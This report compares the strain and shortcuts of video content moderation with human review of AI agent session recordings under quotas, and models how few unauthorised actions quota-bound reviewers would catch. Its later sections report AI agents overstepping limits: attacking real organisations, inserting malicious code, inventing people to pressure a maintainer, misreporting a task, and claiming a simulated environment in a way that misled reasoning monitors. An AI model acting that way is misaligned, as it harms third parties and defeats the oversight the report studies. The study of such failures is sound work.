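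The last row comes from a 2025 survey by Spence and DeMarco of moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas. These moderators' average distress was about half that of the African respondents and only slightly above the 9.9 that Abdelkadir and colleagues give for the general population. If these figures are right, moderation doesn't always leave people badly distressed, and local conditions may explain much of the difference. The African interviewees described expired work permits, low pay and contracts that ended with two days' notice.

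But the two samples may differ in other ways. About 62% of the African respondents had already left the job. If we compare only the current TikTok moderators with those in other regions, the gap shrinks from 11.2 points to 6.5. Recruiting through worker groups may also have attracted people with grievances. Abdelkadir and colleagues say most African moderators belong to union groups, but accept they may have missed those with fewer connections to other moderators. The scores are self-reported, and the researchers recommend medical assessments as a next step.

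### Whether the studies separate workload from exposure

Abdelkadir and colleagues asked moderators how often they saw harmful content, on a seven-step scale from rarely to several times a day. They used a regression to estimate how each factor relates to distress when the others are held constant. Each step up the scale was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or about 5.4 points between the bottom and the top. This is evidence that content matters, although exposure had no clear relationship with well-being.

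Other results are harder to explain by content alone. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower on distress than those who were unemployed. Unemployment may have worsened distress, or healthier people may have found jobs more easily.

The regression contains no measure of quotas, handling time or monitoring, so it can't show how much those contribute. Some of the effect attributed to content may be due to pace. If 3% of videos are graphic, as London moderators estimated, someone who reviews 1,000 a day sees about 30 graphic ones, and someone who reviews 500 sees about 15. The first moderator also has less time per video. In a survey that measures only exposure, any extra distress would appear to come from the videos.

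It is also unclear why former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret the difference as lasting trauma, and their interviewees describe flashbacks and fear of strangers long after leaving. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot rule out that the most distressed moderators were the most likely to leave. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first weeks in the job until after they left.

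Other studies have similar gaps. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues, which covered mainly moderators in Europe and found more distress among those who saw graphic content every day. They also quote a December 2024 Guardian report about a medical assessment in Kenya that found severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in more than 140 Facebook moderators. A diagnosis is stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire. PTSD is by definition a response to traumatic events, so these cases point to the content as a cause, but time pressure and close monitoring might also make it harder for moderators to recover from what they saw.

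Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* is based on 2024 interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. The workers reported insomnia, hair loss, anxiety, depression and intense pressure to meet targets. Some labelled data for AI companies instead of moderating posts. Comparing moderators with labellers who have similar targets but handle harmless data could help isolate the effect of content, but interviews alone can't measure the difference.

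A change at TikTok's London office could have provided a better test. Moderators told Gebrekidan that colleagues in places such as Nairobi used to filter out the most graphic videos before they reached London. When TikTok ended this arrangement, the London moderators saw more graphic material. If their targets stayed the same, measuring their distress before and after the change would have come close to isolating the effect of content, but Gebrekidan's report has only their recollections.

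### A contractor's case against blaming the content

TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to platforms, came to a different conclusion about its own staff. It reported that most moderators feel more overwhelmed by workflow issues, such as abrupt rule changes, unexpected material and complicated procedures, than by graphic content. Its researchers interviewed 34 moderators in the United States and the Philippines and surveyed 166 support staff, including team leaders and mental health professionals.

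TaskUs, a moderation vendor, says its moderators reported no significant negative effects from graphic content, though all participants agreed that severe content was distressing, especially at first. The company says this finding depends on moderators having good preventive wellness support. It also says it provides that support, so the result also serves as advertising for its services. Moderators may be reluctant to tell their employer's researchers that the work is making them ill.

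Its explanation of how pace causes strain is more convincing, because TaskUs sells fast moderation and has little reason to invent this problem. Moderators told the researchers that they usually have clear rules for torture or child abuse, so they can decide without much thought. Bullying, political posts and attacks on a religion are less shocking but harder to judge. These decisions take longer, but the production goal stays the same, so moderators worry about having to rush, which TaskUs says can lower their accuracy scores. Some moderators even preferred graphic content because the decisions were easier.

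If TaskUs is right, removing the most horrifying videos from a queue could make moderators' work less traumatic but more difficult to finish on time, because the harder decisions would make up a larger share of it. An employer that kept the same quota would then replace some of the strain from content with strain from pace.

### Breaks that lower a score

Monitoring can also stop moderators from recovering from the strain of content and pace. At TikTok's London office, wellness sessions didn't count towards the utilisation rate, so a moderator who attended a half-hour session lost about 6% of an eight-hour shift. A moderator told Gebrekidan that nobody could risk taking part because of this.

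Making wellness sessions count wouldn't necessarily make them useful. Sofia, the moderator who had to watch entire live streams, went to them when she felt overwhelmed but didn't find them helpful and wanted proper therapy. All 15 people Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed also found their employers' programmes unhelpful. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, by contrast, 60.6% of moderators contracted to an Asian outsourcing company said its wellness service made them feel valued or heard. The quality of support probably varies a lot between employers.

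In Africa, moderators said that what they told counsellors could reach their managers, so some stopped talking openly and others stopped going. One current TikTok moderator calculated that the two therapists on her shift could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 were working. Equidem reports that some supervisors threatened workers who took more than an hour and a half of well-being breaks a week, or 18 minutes per working day.

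The clearest example of strain from monitoring alone comes from an Ethiopian TikTok moderator whom Abdelkadir and colleagues call Bogale. He might have to review 20 reported videos in an hour, a light load for the job. When he finished early, he had no videos left to review but still couldn't rest, because he had to keep refreshing the empty queue to stop his utilisation rate from dropping. Managers sent warning letters to people whose rate fell too low.

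Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet, relays a Sky News interview with Lynda, a former TikTok employee in Britain who worked as a moderator and later checked the decisions of outside contractors. She said that AI monitored workers all day and that moderators sometimes cried while they kept working, because missing a target could affect their bonus, pay and job security. She and three former colleagues are suing TikTok over dismissals that they attribute to union activity, so the lawsuit may never test her account of the monitoring.

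TikTok called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate. In support, it said that it removed a record 91% of violating content automatically and 95% within 24 hours. These figures don't show whether software monitors moderators or how such monitoring affects them. According to the same article, the company tells moderators to take breaks when they need them and gives them access to a psychological support platform. Lynda and other moderators replied that they didn't feel supported in practice. Both accounts can be true if the company permits breaks but taking them makes its targets harder to meet.

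"Monitored by AI" could also mean anything from software that logs idle minutes to software that watches a worker's face or predicts who will miss a target. Lynda's description is too brief to tell which she meant. The London testimony supports the claim that TikTok tracks time closely, but it doesn't show that AI does the tracking.

### The cases against Meta and Sama in Kenya

Former Facebook moderators have been trying for more than four years to bring their claims to trial in Kenya, where a court could examine internal records that researchers rarely see, including handling times, counselling notes and messages between Meta and its contractors. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) dates the dispute to May 2022, when Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama over working conditions. Another 43 moderators brought a case in March 2023, and reports now put the number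 of petitioners at 184 or 187.

Moderators accuse companies including Meta and Sama of human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union-busting and inflicting mental harm, among other things. Meta says it wasn't directly responsible for hiring or firing the moderators. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

The court decisions so far concern procedure. The two sides agreed to mediation in August 2023, but it didn't end the dispute. On 20 September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026. In April, allAfrica reported that the court had "ruled in favour" of the moderators, but the only order the report described required a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about a written statement. The order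 helps the moderators test Meta's evidence, but it doesn't decide whether Meta harmed them.

Radio Generation reports in *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) that the case was before the labour court again on 19 October 2026, and stresses that the claims are not established findings. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports a claim by 30 former moderators that averages 120 million Kenyan shillings each. The amount claimed does not indicate what a court would award.

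On 19 August 2026, Kenya's National Assembly passed a bill that would make outsourcing companies answer for workers' claims even if another company benefits from the work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) says this would in effect free Meta from legal responsibility. The bill was still awaiting the president's assent in late September, and a search found no later report that he had signed it. It is unclear how the bill would affect the existing cases.

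In November, a Kenyan dispute over who should pay was still going on, both in and outside court. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and for investigations into the companies. According to Equidem, a Spanish court has already recognised one moderator's trauma as a work-related injury. Unlike the Kenyan courts, it ruled on harm, but one case can't show how common such injuries are or what share of them a slower pace would have prevented.

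### Whether strain makes reviews worse

Moderators' strain also matters to users if it makes moderators miss violations or remove harmless posts. Lynda said that working quickly under pressure causes mistakes and leaves harmful videos online. Her claim is credible because she checked other people's decisions, but it is about speed, and a rested moderator working at the same pace might make the same mistakes. None of the studies above compares moderators' distress with their error rates.

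Fatigue is the most plausible link between strain and missed violations. Equidem's interviewees reported insomnia, and tired people generally find it harder to concentrate. The closest measurement is of the reviewer of AI-generated ads who marked fewer faults as the session went on, but boredom could also explain that. Tired moderators probably miss more, but there are no figures for how much more.

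The evidence that moderators become numb is better. Luke, a London moderator, told Gebrekidan that he would compare a disturbing video with a worse one he had seen, and that he eventually became "a machine with no emotions". Moderators in Africa described detaching themselves in similar ways. TaskUs says its staff get used to the work within four weeks, which it presents as a success. Workers and a contractor report this change for opposite reasons, so it probably happens often, even if they disagree about whether it is healthy.

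Becoming less shocked by videos could help or hurt a moderator's decisions. A beheading breaks the rules no matter how the moderator feels about it, and someone who is less shocked may look at the screen more carefully. But a moderator deciding whether a video is disturbing enough for an age restriction might judge it too mildly after watching hundreds of worse ones. Luke also said that watching conspiracy theories changed his thinking and his politics. A moderator who starts to believe a false claim may stop flagging it. None of these studies tested for either kind of error.

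Some review software greys out part of an image to hide disturbing details. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that this could make her miss a violation and lower her accuracy score. Moderators with strict targets may therefore turn the protection off and see more disturbing material. An employer could avoid penalising moderators who leave it on by allowing them extra time to check an obscured image in stages.

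The sources contain almost nothing about absence, and no study gives absence rates or compares them with missed violations. The effect of an absence would depend on who can take over. If one of YouTube's six Slovak moderators fell ill, for example, the group would lose a sixth of its members. A large English-language team could cover the same absence much more easily.

Turnover could do more lasting damage, because new moderators have to learn the rules from scratch. About 85% of the African respondents had worked in moderation for three years or less. We can't infer that strain drove people out, since some were still in the job and others had been laid off or had their contracts expire. The effect of turnover on moderation quality hasn't been measured either. But if moderators learn to cope with short deadlines, as patent examiners seem to, a contractor that replaces them every two years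 keeps losing the people best able to work at its pace.

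## Whether agent session recordings resemble moderated videos

The argument from video moderation to agent review has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The material is alike, because both jobs consist of watching footage for something that breaks a rule.
2. The judgement is alike, because both kinds of reviewer compare what they see with a rule and record a decision.
3. The incentives would be alike, because an employer could set the same kind of quota and accuracy target for both.
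4. The results would therefore be alike, including the shortcuts, the missed violations and the strain.

Differences between agent session recordings and moderated videos wouldn't necessarily make agent review more reliable. If an unauthorised action is harder to spot than a beheading, for example, reviewers could miss more than moderators do under the same quota.

### One click in twelve minutes

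London's TikTok moderators had an average of 20.9 seconds per video under their latest reported quota. Computer sessions can last much longer. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents 166 hours of screen recordings collected to test how well AI models judge computer work. The recordings show people rather than agents using office, design and system software. If the 166 hours cover all 850 recordings, the average length is just under 12 minutes. The median test item has 121 steps, such as clicks, scrolls and text entries.

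Other sessions are short. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 sessions of agents operating Android phones, and only 12 had more than 48 screenshots. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in real use, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before someone intervened. A recording of ten steps may be no longer than a TikTok video, so the first premise is roughly right about the length of many sessions.

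The comparison is less accurate about where the evidence appears. Violence in a video often fills the frame for several seconds, whereas an unauthorised action in an agent session may take one click. In one *AgentHorizon* example, someone updates a project board as requested but also posts to a channel that the whole staff can read. The board looks right at the end, and Claude Opus 4.7, one of the AI models tested, accepted the session as a success.

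Skipping footage does little harm if the only question is whether the agent finished its task. When Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini as a judge, it judged 90.8% of the phone sessions correctly with up to 48 screenshots and 89.6% with at most eight, even though the lower limit cut material from 62% of the sessions. People may skip less skilfully than software, but the last few screens usually show them the outcome too. Those screens don't show a box that the agent ticked earlier. In the train ticket example, a reviewer who jumped to the end would see that the agent had bought the ticket but miss that it had stored the company's card.

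Among moderated videos, agent session recordings therefore most resemble the long Facebook videos that Sama's moderators could approve after 15 seconds if nothing looked suspicious. Most of the quota figures are for short TikTok clips, which are less similar.

### The same deletion, permitted and forbidden

Two invented sessions take place in an office that keeps old drafts in a shared folder. On Monday, an employee tells an agent to delete all drafts from before 2024. The agent sorts the folder by date, selects a file called "budget draft", presses delete and confirms. On Tuesday, the folder is identical, but another employee asks for a list of all drafts from before 2024 so that the finance team can decide which to keep. The agent sorts the folder, types up the list, then selects "budget draft", presses delete and confirms.

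The few seconds in which the file disappears look the same in both recordings, but on Monday the agent was following the instruction, and on Tuesday it acted without authorisation and made a decision that belonged to the finance team.

Even with the instruction, a reviewer may not be able to judge a deletion. If the office forbids agents to delete financial records, Monday's deletion could have broken the operator's rules even though the employee asked for it. If Tuesday's employee had typed "you can delete the budget draft" three minutes earlier, that deletion was fine. A reviewer has to read the instruction, the agent's permissions and the earlier steps within the time budget.

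Lù and colleagues built *AgentHorizon* on the same idea. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded someone carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions in each pair, so that a recording that was right under one became wrong under the other. When they hid the instructions from an AI model called Qwen 3.6 27B, it had almost no basis for judging the recordings and rated 98.9% of them successful, whether or not they matched the missing instruction.

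Even with the right instruction, reviewers couldn't settle every case. The collection began with 850 recordings, each paired with the instruction the person was trying to follow. The researchers excluded 327 of these pairs, or 38%, because reviewers had raised concerns that nobody could resolve. Some of the concerns may have been about recording quality, but 38% is still a lot for recordings of people who were trying to do as instructed.

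Moderators also depend on context, as with the word "Woyane", so the second premise is partly true. But moderation includes many items that a trained person can recognise at a glance, such as nudity, and these help moderators keep up with a quota. Agent recordings contain fewer such items, because deleting, paying and sending are all ordinary actions for an agent, so reviewing them resembles the hardest part of moderation. Agent reviewers do have one advantage, which is that someone has usually written the instruction down, whereas a moderator can rarely find out what a stranger meant by a joke.

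### How well people agree about agent sessions

Researchers already ask people to judge agent sessions, usually from screenshots and a list of the agent's actions. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts judged 1,302 sessions in which agents used websites. They noted whether the agent reached its goal, took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, or kept repeating itself. A second expert checked one subset and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases. The nine graduate students who judged Wang and colleagues' phone sessions agreed 88.4% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement in both studies, so Cohen's kappa would be between 0.75 and 0.8. In the Tigray study, by comparison, knowledgeable participants initially disagreed on 71% of posts.

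However, an agent can reach its goal and still break the rules. Two other studies measured agreement on questions closer to whether an action was unauthorised. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators used a written safety criterion for each case to judge whether agents had acted safely, and agreed on 210 of 216 sessions (97.2%). In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled single actions as in line with the task or not, and reached a kappa of 0.84. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. People seem to agree well about an action once someone shows it to them and tells them what counts as a violation.

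People agree much less when they have to find the step themselves. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students searched records of failed sessions, averaging 156 steps, for the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. In one session, an agent planning a trip read a hotel's price per night as the price for two nights, and its later checks repeated the mistake. When two students judged the same session, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. They disagreed this often even though they had AI summaries to help them navigate and knew in advance that every session had failed. But a reviewer who only has to decide whether a session contains a violation doesn't need to trace its origin, so agreement on that would probably be higher than 40.3%.

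Naming the type of problem is also hard. In *ATBench* (2026), three students with a background in agent safety classified 50 unsafe sessions. Their labels matched the final ones in 60% to 72% of cases for how the agent failed, and in 80% to 88% for the resulting harm. If reviewers had to choose from a list of violations, as moderators do, part of their disagreement would be about the category.

Detailed criteria help reviewers agree. The ten students in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) marked sessions against a list of requirements, and agreed about completion 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent. They also recorded the step that caused a failure separately from the step where it first became visible. A reviewer who skims until something looks wrong may find only the step where the failure became visible.

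Few of these studies give handling times. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that three data scientists with more than ten years' experience took about 20 minutes to review each customer service session and 30 minutes for each coding session. They read text records and only had to check errors that an AI model had already flagged. The paper also cites earlier work in which people took about two hours to annotate an agent's attempt at a programming problem. An experienced engineer would need about one hour to solve such a problem, so a thorough review can take longer than doing the work.

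*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest reviews. Twelve employees of a technology company checked answers that an agent had found on the web, with a timer that turned red after five minutes. They took just under four minutes on average.

| Study | What people judged | Time per session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | Whether a web task succeeded | Not given | 89.3% agreement |
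| Wang and colleagues | Whether a phone task succeeded | Not given | 88.4% agreement |
| *LPS-Bench* | Whether a session met a given safety criterion | Not given | 97.2% agreement |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Whether a single action fitted the task | Not given | Kappa of 0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which step introduced the error | Not given | 40.3% agreement |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Whether a flagged error was real and well explained | 20 to 30 minutes | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement) |
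| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Whether the agent's answer was correct | Just under 4 minutes | 73% to 77% accuracy |

Most of the table measures agreement, not correctness. Only the last row compares people's verdicts with answers that the researchers had established beforehand.

### Errors that look reasonable

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were far more likely to approve a bad session than to reject a good one, a difference that the accuracy figures obscure. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The paper's confidence scores imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54% recall) with the standard display and the same number with the improved one. They wrongly rejected only two of the 24 correct answers with the standard display and none with the improved one. They made these errors even though they had about 11 times as long as a London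 moderator has for a video.

The improved display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant screenshots. It made participants slightly faster and more confident. Among those who missed an error, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, so a supervisor who trusted confident reviewers more would have been misled in this study. These numbers are rough because there were only 12 participants, and checking facts on the web isn't the same as looking for unauthorised actions.

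In an earlier round of the same research, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. They also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

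Programmers make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

Moderators under a quota also tend to approve, but none of these people had a quota, so part of the problem seems to come from the recordings themselves. An agent that makes a mistake usually carries on as if nothing had happened, and its later steps look competent. A tight quota would probably lower recall further, but removing it wouldn't bring recall anywhere near 100%.

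### Quotas and complaints

The third premise is the least certain. *AgentRewardBench*, *Counsel* and *LongRCA Bench* describe their annotators' work without mentioning a quota. Wang and colleagues' students judged sessions as part of their funded research, without extra pay. These are small groups with an interest in careful labels, so we can infer little from their working conditions about those at a contractor with 500 reviewers.

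*AgentHorizon* comes closest to commercial review. A data vendor checked the 850 mismatched pairs in 212.5 hours, or exactly 15 minutes each. The round figure suggests that the vendor counted a standard allowance instead of measuring handling times. If so, the reviewers had something like a time budget, but there is no sign of consequences for exceeding it. They confirmed all 850 pairs as mismatches. Someone who confirmed every pair without watching would have produced the same result, and the researchers didn't measure agreement between independent reviewers.

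Equidem's interviews about pressure to meet targets included data labellers for AI companies, which indirectly supports the premise. A company that wanted thousands of agent sessions reviewed could easily hire the same contractors, who already know how to run a quota. That makes moderation-style incentives likely, but these studies don't document any review of agent recordings under a quota.

People also take shortcuts without a quota. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits for an agent in advance, planned with it, watched it work or reviewed the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which appears to draw on the same interviews, reports that the developers used spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

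Even under identical quotas, agent reviewers would get less feedback than video moderators. The owner of a wrongly removed video may appeal, and viewers can report one that a moderator wrongly approved, but an agent session has no audience. If a reviewer approves Tuesday's session, the mistake may go unnoticed until the finance team looks for the budget draft, perhaps months later, and the team may then assume that a colleague deleted it.

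Wrongly flagging Monday's session may not cause a complaint either. The agent has no stake in the decision, and the employee who gave the instruction may never hear about it. If the company uses approved sessions to train new agents, a wrongly rejected one is left out of the training data. Without complaints or appeals, the reviewers' employer would have to rely on rechecks and test sessions for feedback on their decisions.

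Some errors would still be noticed, such as an email to the whole staff or a strange payment on a card statement. If the office had kept the recording, it could then find out who approved the action.

### Logs and final states

Agent reviewers could also have better evidence than moderators. A computer can list the files in a folder before and after a session. For both invented sessions, comparing the two lists would reveal the missing budget draft within seconds. Instead of searching at length, the reviewer would only have to decide whether the agent was allowed to delete it, and annotators agreed well when judging single actions. TikTok's software also marks suspicious frames for moderators, but those marks are guesses, whereas comparing the lists establishes that a file is missing.

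Comparing the system before and after a session doesn't show that an agent read a confidential document, or switched off a security warning and later switched it on again. A log of every action would show both, but a reviewer may find a log of several hundred lines no easier to search than the footage.

The source of the log also matters. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the agent reported adding three items to a restaurant order, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A record made by the operating system or the website is much better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account.

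Automatic checks can be too strict as well. The rule-based checks in *AgentRewardBench* recognised only 55.9% of the sessions that the experts judged successful. In one case, the correct answer was "Acadia National Park", and the checker rejected a full sentence that named the park. Checks for unauthorised changes might similarly flag harmless temporary files, and reviewers who see many false alarms may start dismissing real ones.

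AI models could flag suspicious sessions instead. In the main test set of *AgentRewardBench*, 72 of 1,106 sessions (6.5%) had possible side effects, a count inferred from the published recall figures. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, caught 66 of them, but its precision was only 7.7%, so it must have flagged about 860 sessions. People would still have to review more than three-quarters of the sessions. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, did better on the hard part of *AgentHorizon*, where it rejected 90% of the mismatched recordings and wrongly rejected 28% of the valid ones. Those recordings include deliberate near misses, so its rates on ordinary agent sessions could be quite different.

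It is hard to predict from an agent's accuracy alone how much work remains for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### The strain that would remain

Most agent recordings would not contain the disturbing material that moderators find hardest to forget. Wang and colleagues say that their phone sessions showed routine app screens and nothing offensive, but their agents used simulated phones without real accounts. An agent that sorts a company's complaints inbox or gathers evidence of war crimes could display material as disturbing as anything on TikTok, and the person reviewing the recording might be less prepared for it than a moderator would be.

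The pace of work would also strain people who review agent sessions if employers set similar quotas. Each decision might even be more stressful, because agent review consists largely of the ambiguous cases that TaskUs's moderators found stressful under a production goal. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found the amount of material to verify overwhelming, even though they had only a few sessions to check and no pay at stake.

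Boredom could be a larger problem in reviewing agent sessions than in moderating videos. TikTok moderators see a new video about every 20 seconds, while someone watching an agent fill in a spreadsheet may see nothing of interest for half an hour. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but the reviewer of AI-generated ads showed a similar decline.

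Monitoring of moderators depends little on what they review, so it would carry over to agent sessions too. Bogale, the Ethiopian moderator who had to keep refreshing an empty queue, would have had to do the same if the queue had been for agent sessions. Software that counts clicks and decisions might even classify careful reviewers as idle, because someone watching a 30-minute recording closely may not touch the mouse until it ends.

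## What a moderation quota would yield on agent recordings

A search found no published results from people reviewing agent recordings under a quota, so this section estimates the yield. Suppose a company has 10,000 recordings and gives reviewers as little time per recording as TikTok moderators in London said they had per video.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the queue | 10,000 | Invented |
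| Length of each recording | 30 minutes | Invented |
| Recordings with an unauthorised action | 100, with one action each | Invented |
| Time the action is visible | 20 seconds | Invented |
| Time budget | 20.9 seconds per recording | London moderators' testimony |
| Playback | Double speed | London moderators' testimony |
| What the reviewer watches | One continuous segment from a random point | Invented |
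| Chance of recognising an action that appears in the segment | 80% | Invented |
| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | 2% | Invented |

In 20.9 seconds at double speed, a reviewer sees about 42 seconds of footage, or 2.3% of the recording. The chance of seeing some of the action is slightly higher, because the segment only has to overlap part of it:

(41.8 + 20) / 1,800 ≈ 3.4%

A more exact figure is about 3.5%, because neither the segment nor the action can run past the end of the recording. The action appears on the reviewer's screen in three or four of the 100 sessions. If reviewers recognize it 80% of the time it appears, they find about three and miss about 97.

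They also wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 harmless sessions. Only about three of the 201 flagged sessions contain an unauthorised action, a precision of 1.4%. Yet if a flawless analyst checked all 10,000 decisions, the accuracy score would be about 97%. That would meet every target that moderators have reported, although approving every session unseen would score higher, at 99%.

This estimate generously assumes that reviewers spend all 20.9 seconds watching, with no time to read the agent's instructions or record a decision, and that even a brief glimpse of the action counts as seeing it. If they had to see all 20 seconds of the action, they would find only one of the 100.

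The random continuous segment, however, is a poor way to search. A reviewer could drag the slider through the recording and look at 20 evenly spaced glimpses of about two seconds each. That is the same 42 seconds of footage, but one of the glimpses would overlap the action about 25% of the time. If reviewers recognised the action in 40% of those cases, they would find about ten in every 100. This is still a low yield, and the estimate leaves out the time each jump takes.

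### Which assumptions matter

| Change from the original estimate | Sessions with an unauthorised action | Found on average | Harmless sessions flagged | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.8 | 198 | 97% |
| Fewer unauthorised actions | 10 | 0.3 | 200 | 98% |
| More unauthorised actions | 820 | 22.7 | 184 | 90% |
| Action visible for 2 seconds | 100 | 1.9 | 198 | 97% |
| Action visible for 5 minutes | 100 | 15.5 | 198 | 97% |
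| Recognition of 40% | 100 | 1.4 | 198 | 97% |
| Recognition of 100% | 100 | 3.5 | 198 | 97% |

Making reviewers better at recognizing the action would hardly help, because the action is usually in the part of the recording that nobody watches. Training them would therefore be a poor first step. The length of the action matters more, but reviewers still miss about 85 out of 100 actions that stay on screen for five minutes.

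The figure of 820 sessions is based on a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents attempted a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 runs (8.2%) they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

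This rate is atypically high. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of the instructions were also misconfigured, which made the task seem impossible by permitted means. The rate also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten runs in 43 attempts, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other in 35 attempts, and the remaining five models produced none.

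The actions were also much longer than the 20 seconds the estimate assumed. If each of the 820 stayed on screen for six minutes, reviewers would find about 150 instead of 23. But AISI discovered the incident when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, not by watching agents. Staff then searched the records of all 122 runs with software and expert reading.

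At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, so a queue of 10,000 sessions would usually contain no break-ins, but reviewers would still flag about 200 sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with AISI's, because Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts to deceive people.

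These sessions can be far longer than half an hour. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that the runs with break-ins lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Forty-two seconds is about 0.1% of a ten-hour recording.

### Software that chooses the segment

Reviewers would do much better if software chose which 42 seconds they watched. Suppose the software picks a segment containing the action in 70 of the 100 sessions (another invented figure). With the same 80% recognition rate, reviewers would catch the action in 56 sessions. They would see it but fail to recognise it in 14, and never see it in the other 30.

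The accuracy score rises only from 97.0% to 97.6%, even though reviewers find 20 times as many unauthorised actions. A manager who looked only at the score could easily decide the software wasn't worth its price.

Even perfect reviewers would find no more than 70 harmful sessions, because the software would miss the rest. False alarms could also increase, because the software would show reviewers the most suspicious 42 seconds of every harmless session. If reviewers wrongly flagged 6% of those sessions instead of 2%, they would raise 594 false alarms while finding 56 harmful sessions.

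How realistic the 70 is depends on the footage. In *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding*, Yu (2026) tested software that locates violations in short videos about loans, insurance and investments from two Chinese platforms. The software looked for moments that might steer viewers toward fraud, such as a caption inviting them to a private chat group or a QR code flashing up. An existing system read only the on-screen text, and Yu added a model that also examines the picture and gives a start and end time for each suspicious moment.

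About half the moments in the test videos had no telltale text, and the text-only system missed almost all of these. One version of the new software found 60% of them, and its recall averaged 67% across the four categories of violation. Yu counted a detection as correct if the category was right, even when the software marked the wrong part of the video, so the 67% is not as close to the invented 70% as it looks.

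The locations it predicted were much less reliable. The predicted and actual intervals shared at least half of the total time they covered for only 8.7% of the violations. A version trained differently reached 15.9%, but its average recall was only 55%. A reviewer doesn't need such a close match, since a few seconds of overlap may be enough to notice the problem. Yu doesn't report how often the software met a looser standard, so the share of reviewers it would send to the right place is unknown.

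Many of the software's misses would also be a problem in agent recordings. In a sample of its errors, 34% were visual moments it had failed to find, mostly gestures that were partly hidden and QR codes shown for less than a second. An agent ticks a box just as quickly. During training, the model received 128 evenly spaced frames per video. In a 30-minute recording, that would be one frame every 14 seconds, so a 20-second action would appear in one or two frames and a two-second action usually in none.

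Yu doesn't claim a measured saving in review time, because any saving depends on how reviewers behave and how the queue works. Reviewers who don't trust the software may watch the whole video anyway. Every test video contained at least one violation, so the study can't show how many harmless videos the software would send to reviewers.

A selection error in Anthropic's search hid an entire incident. The first automated search skipped a set of records of sessions that also had internet access. Anthropic found these records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million records, selected 9.2 million in a first pass for closer review by Claude, and found nothing else as serious.

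Software can also misjudge the right record. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and the monitors missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. If reviewers see only what such a monitor selects, an agent's mistaken explanation can prevent them from seeing its most harmful action.

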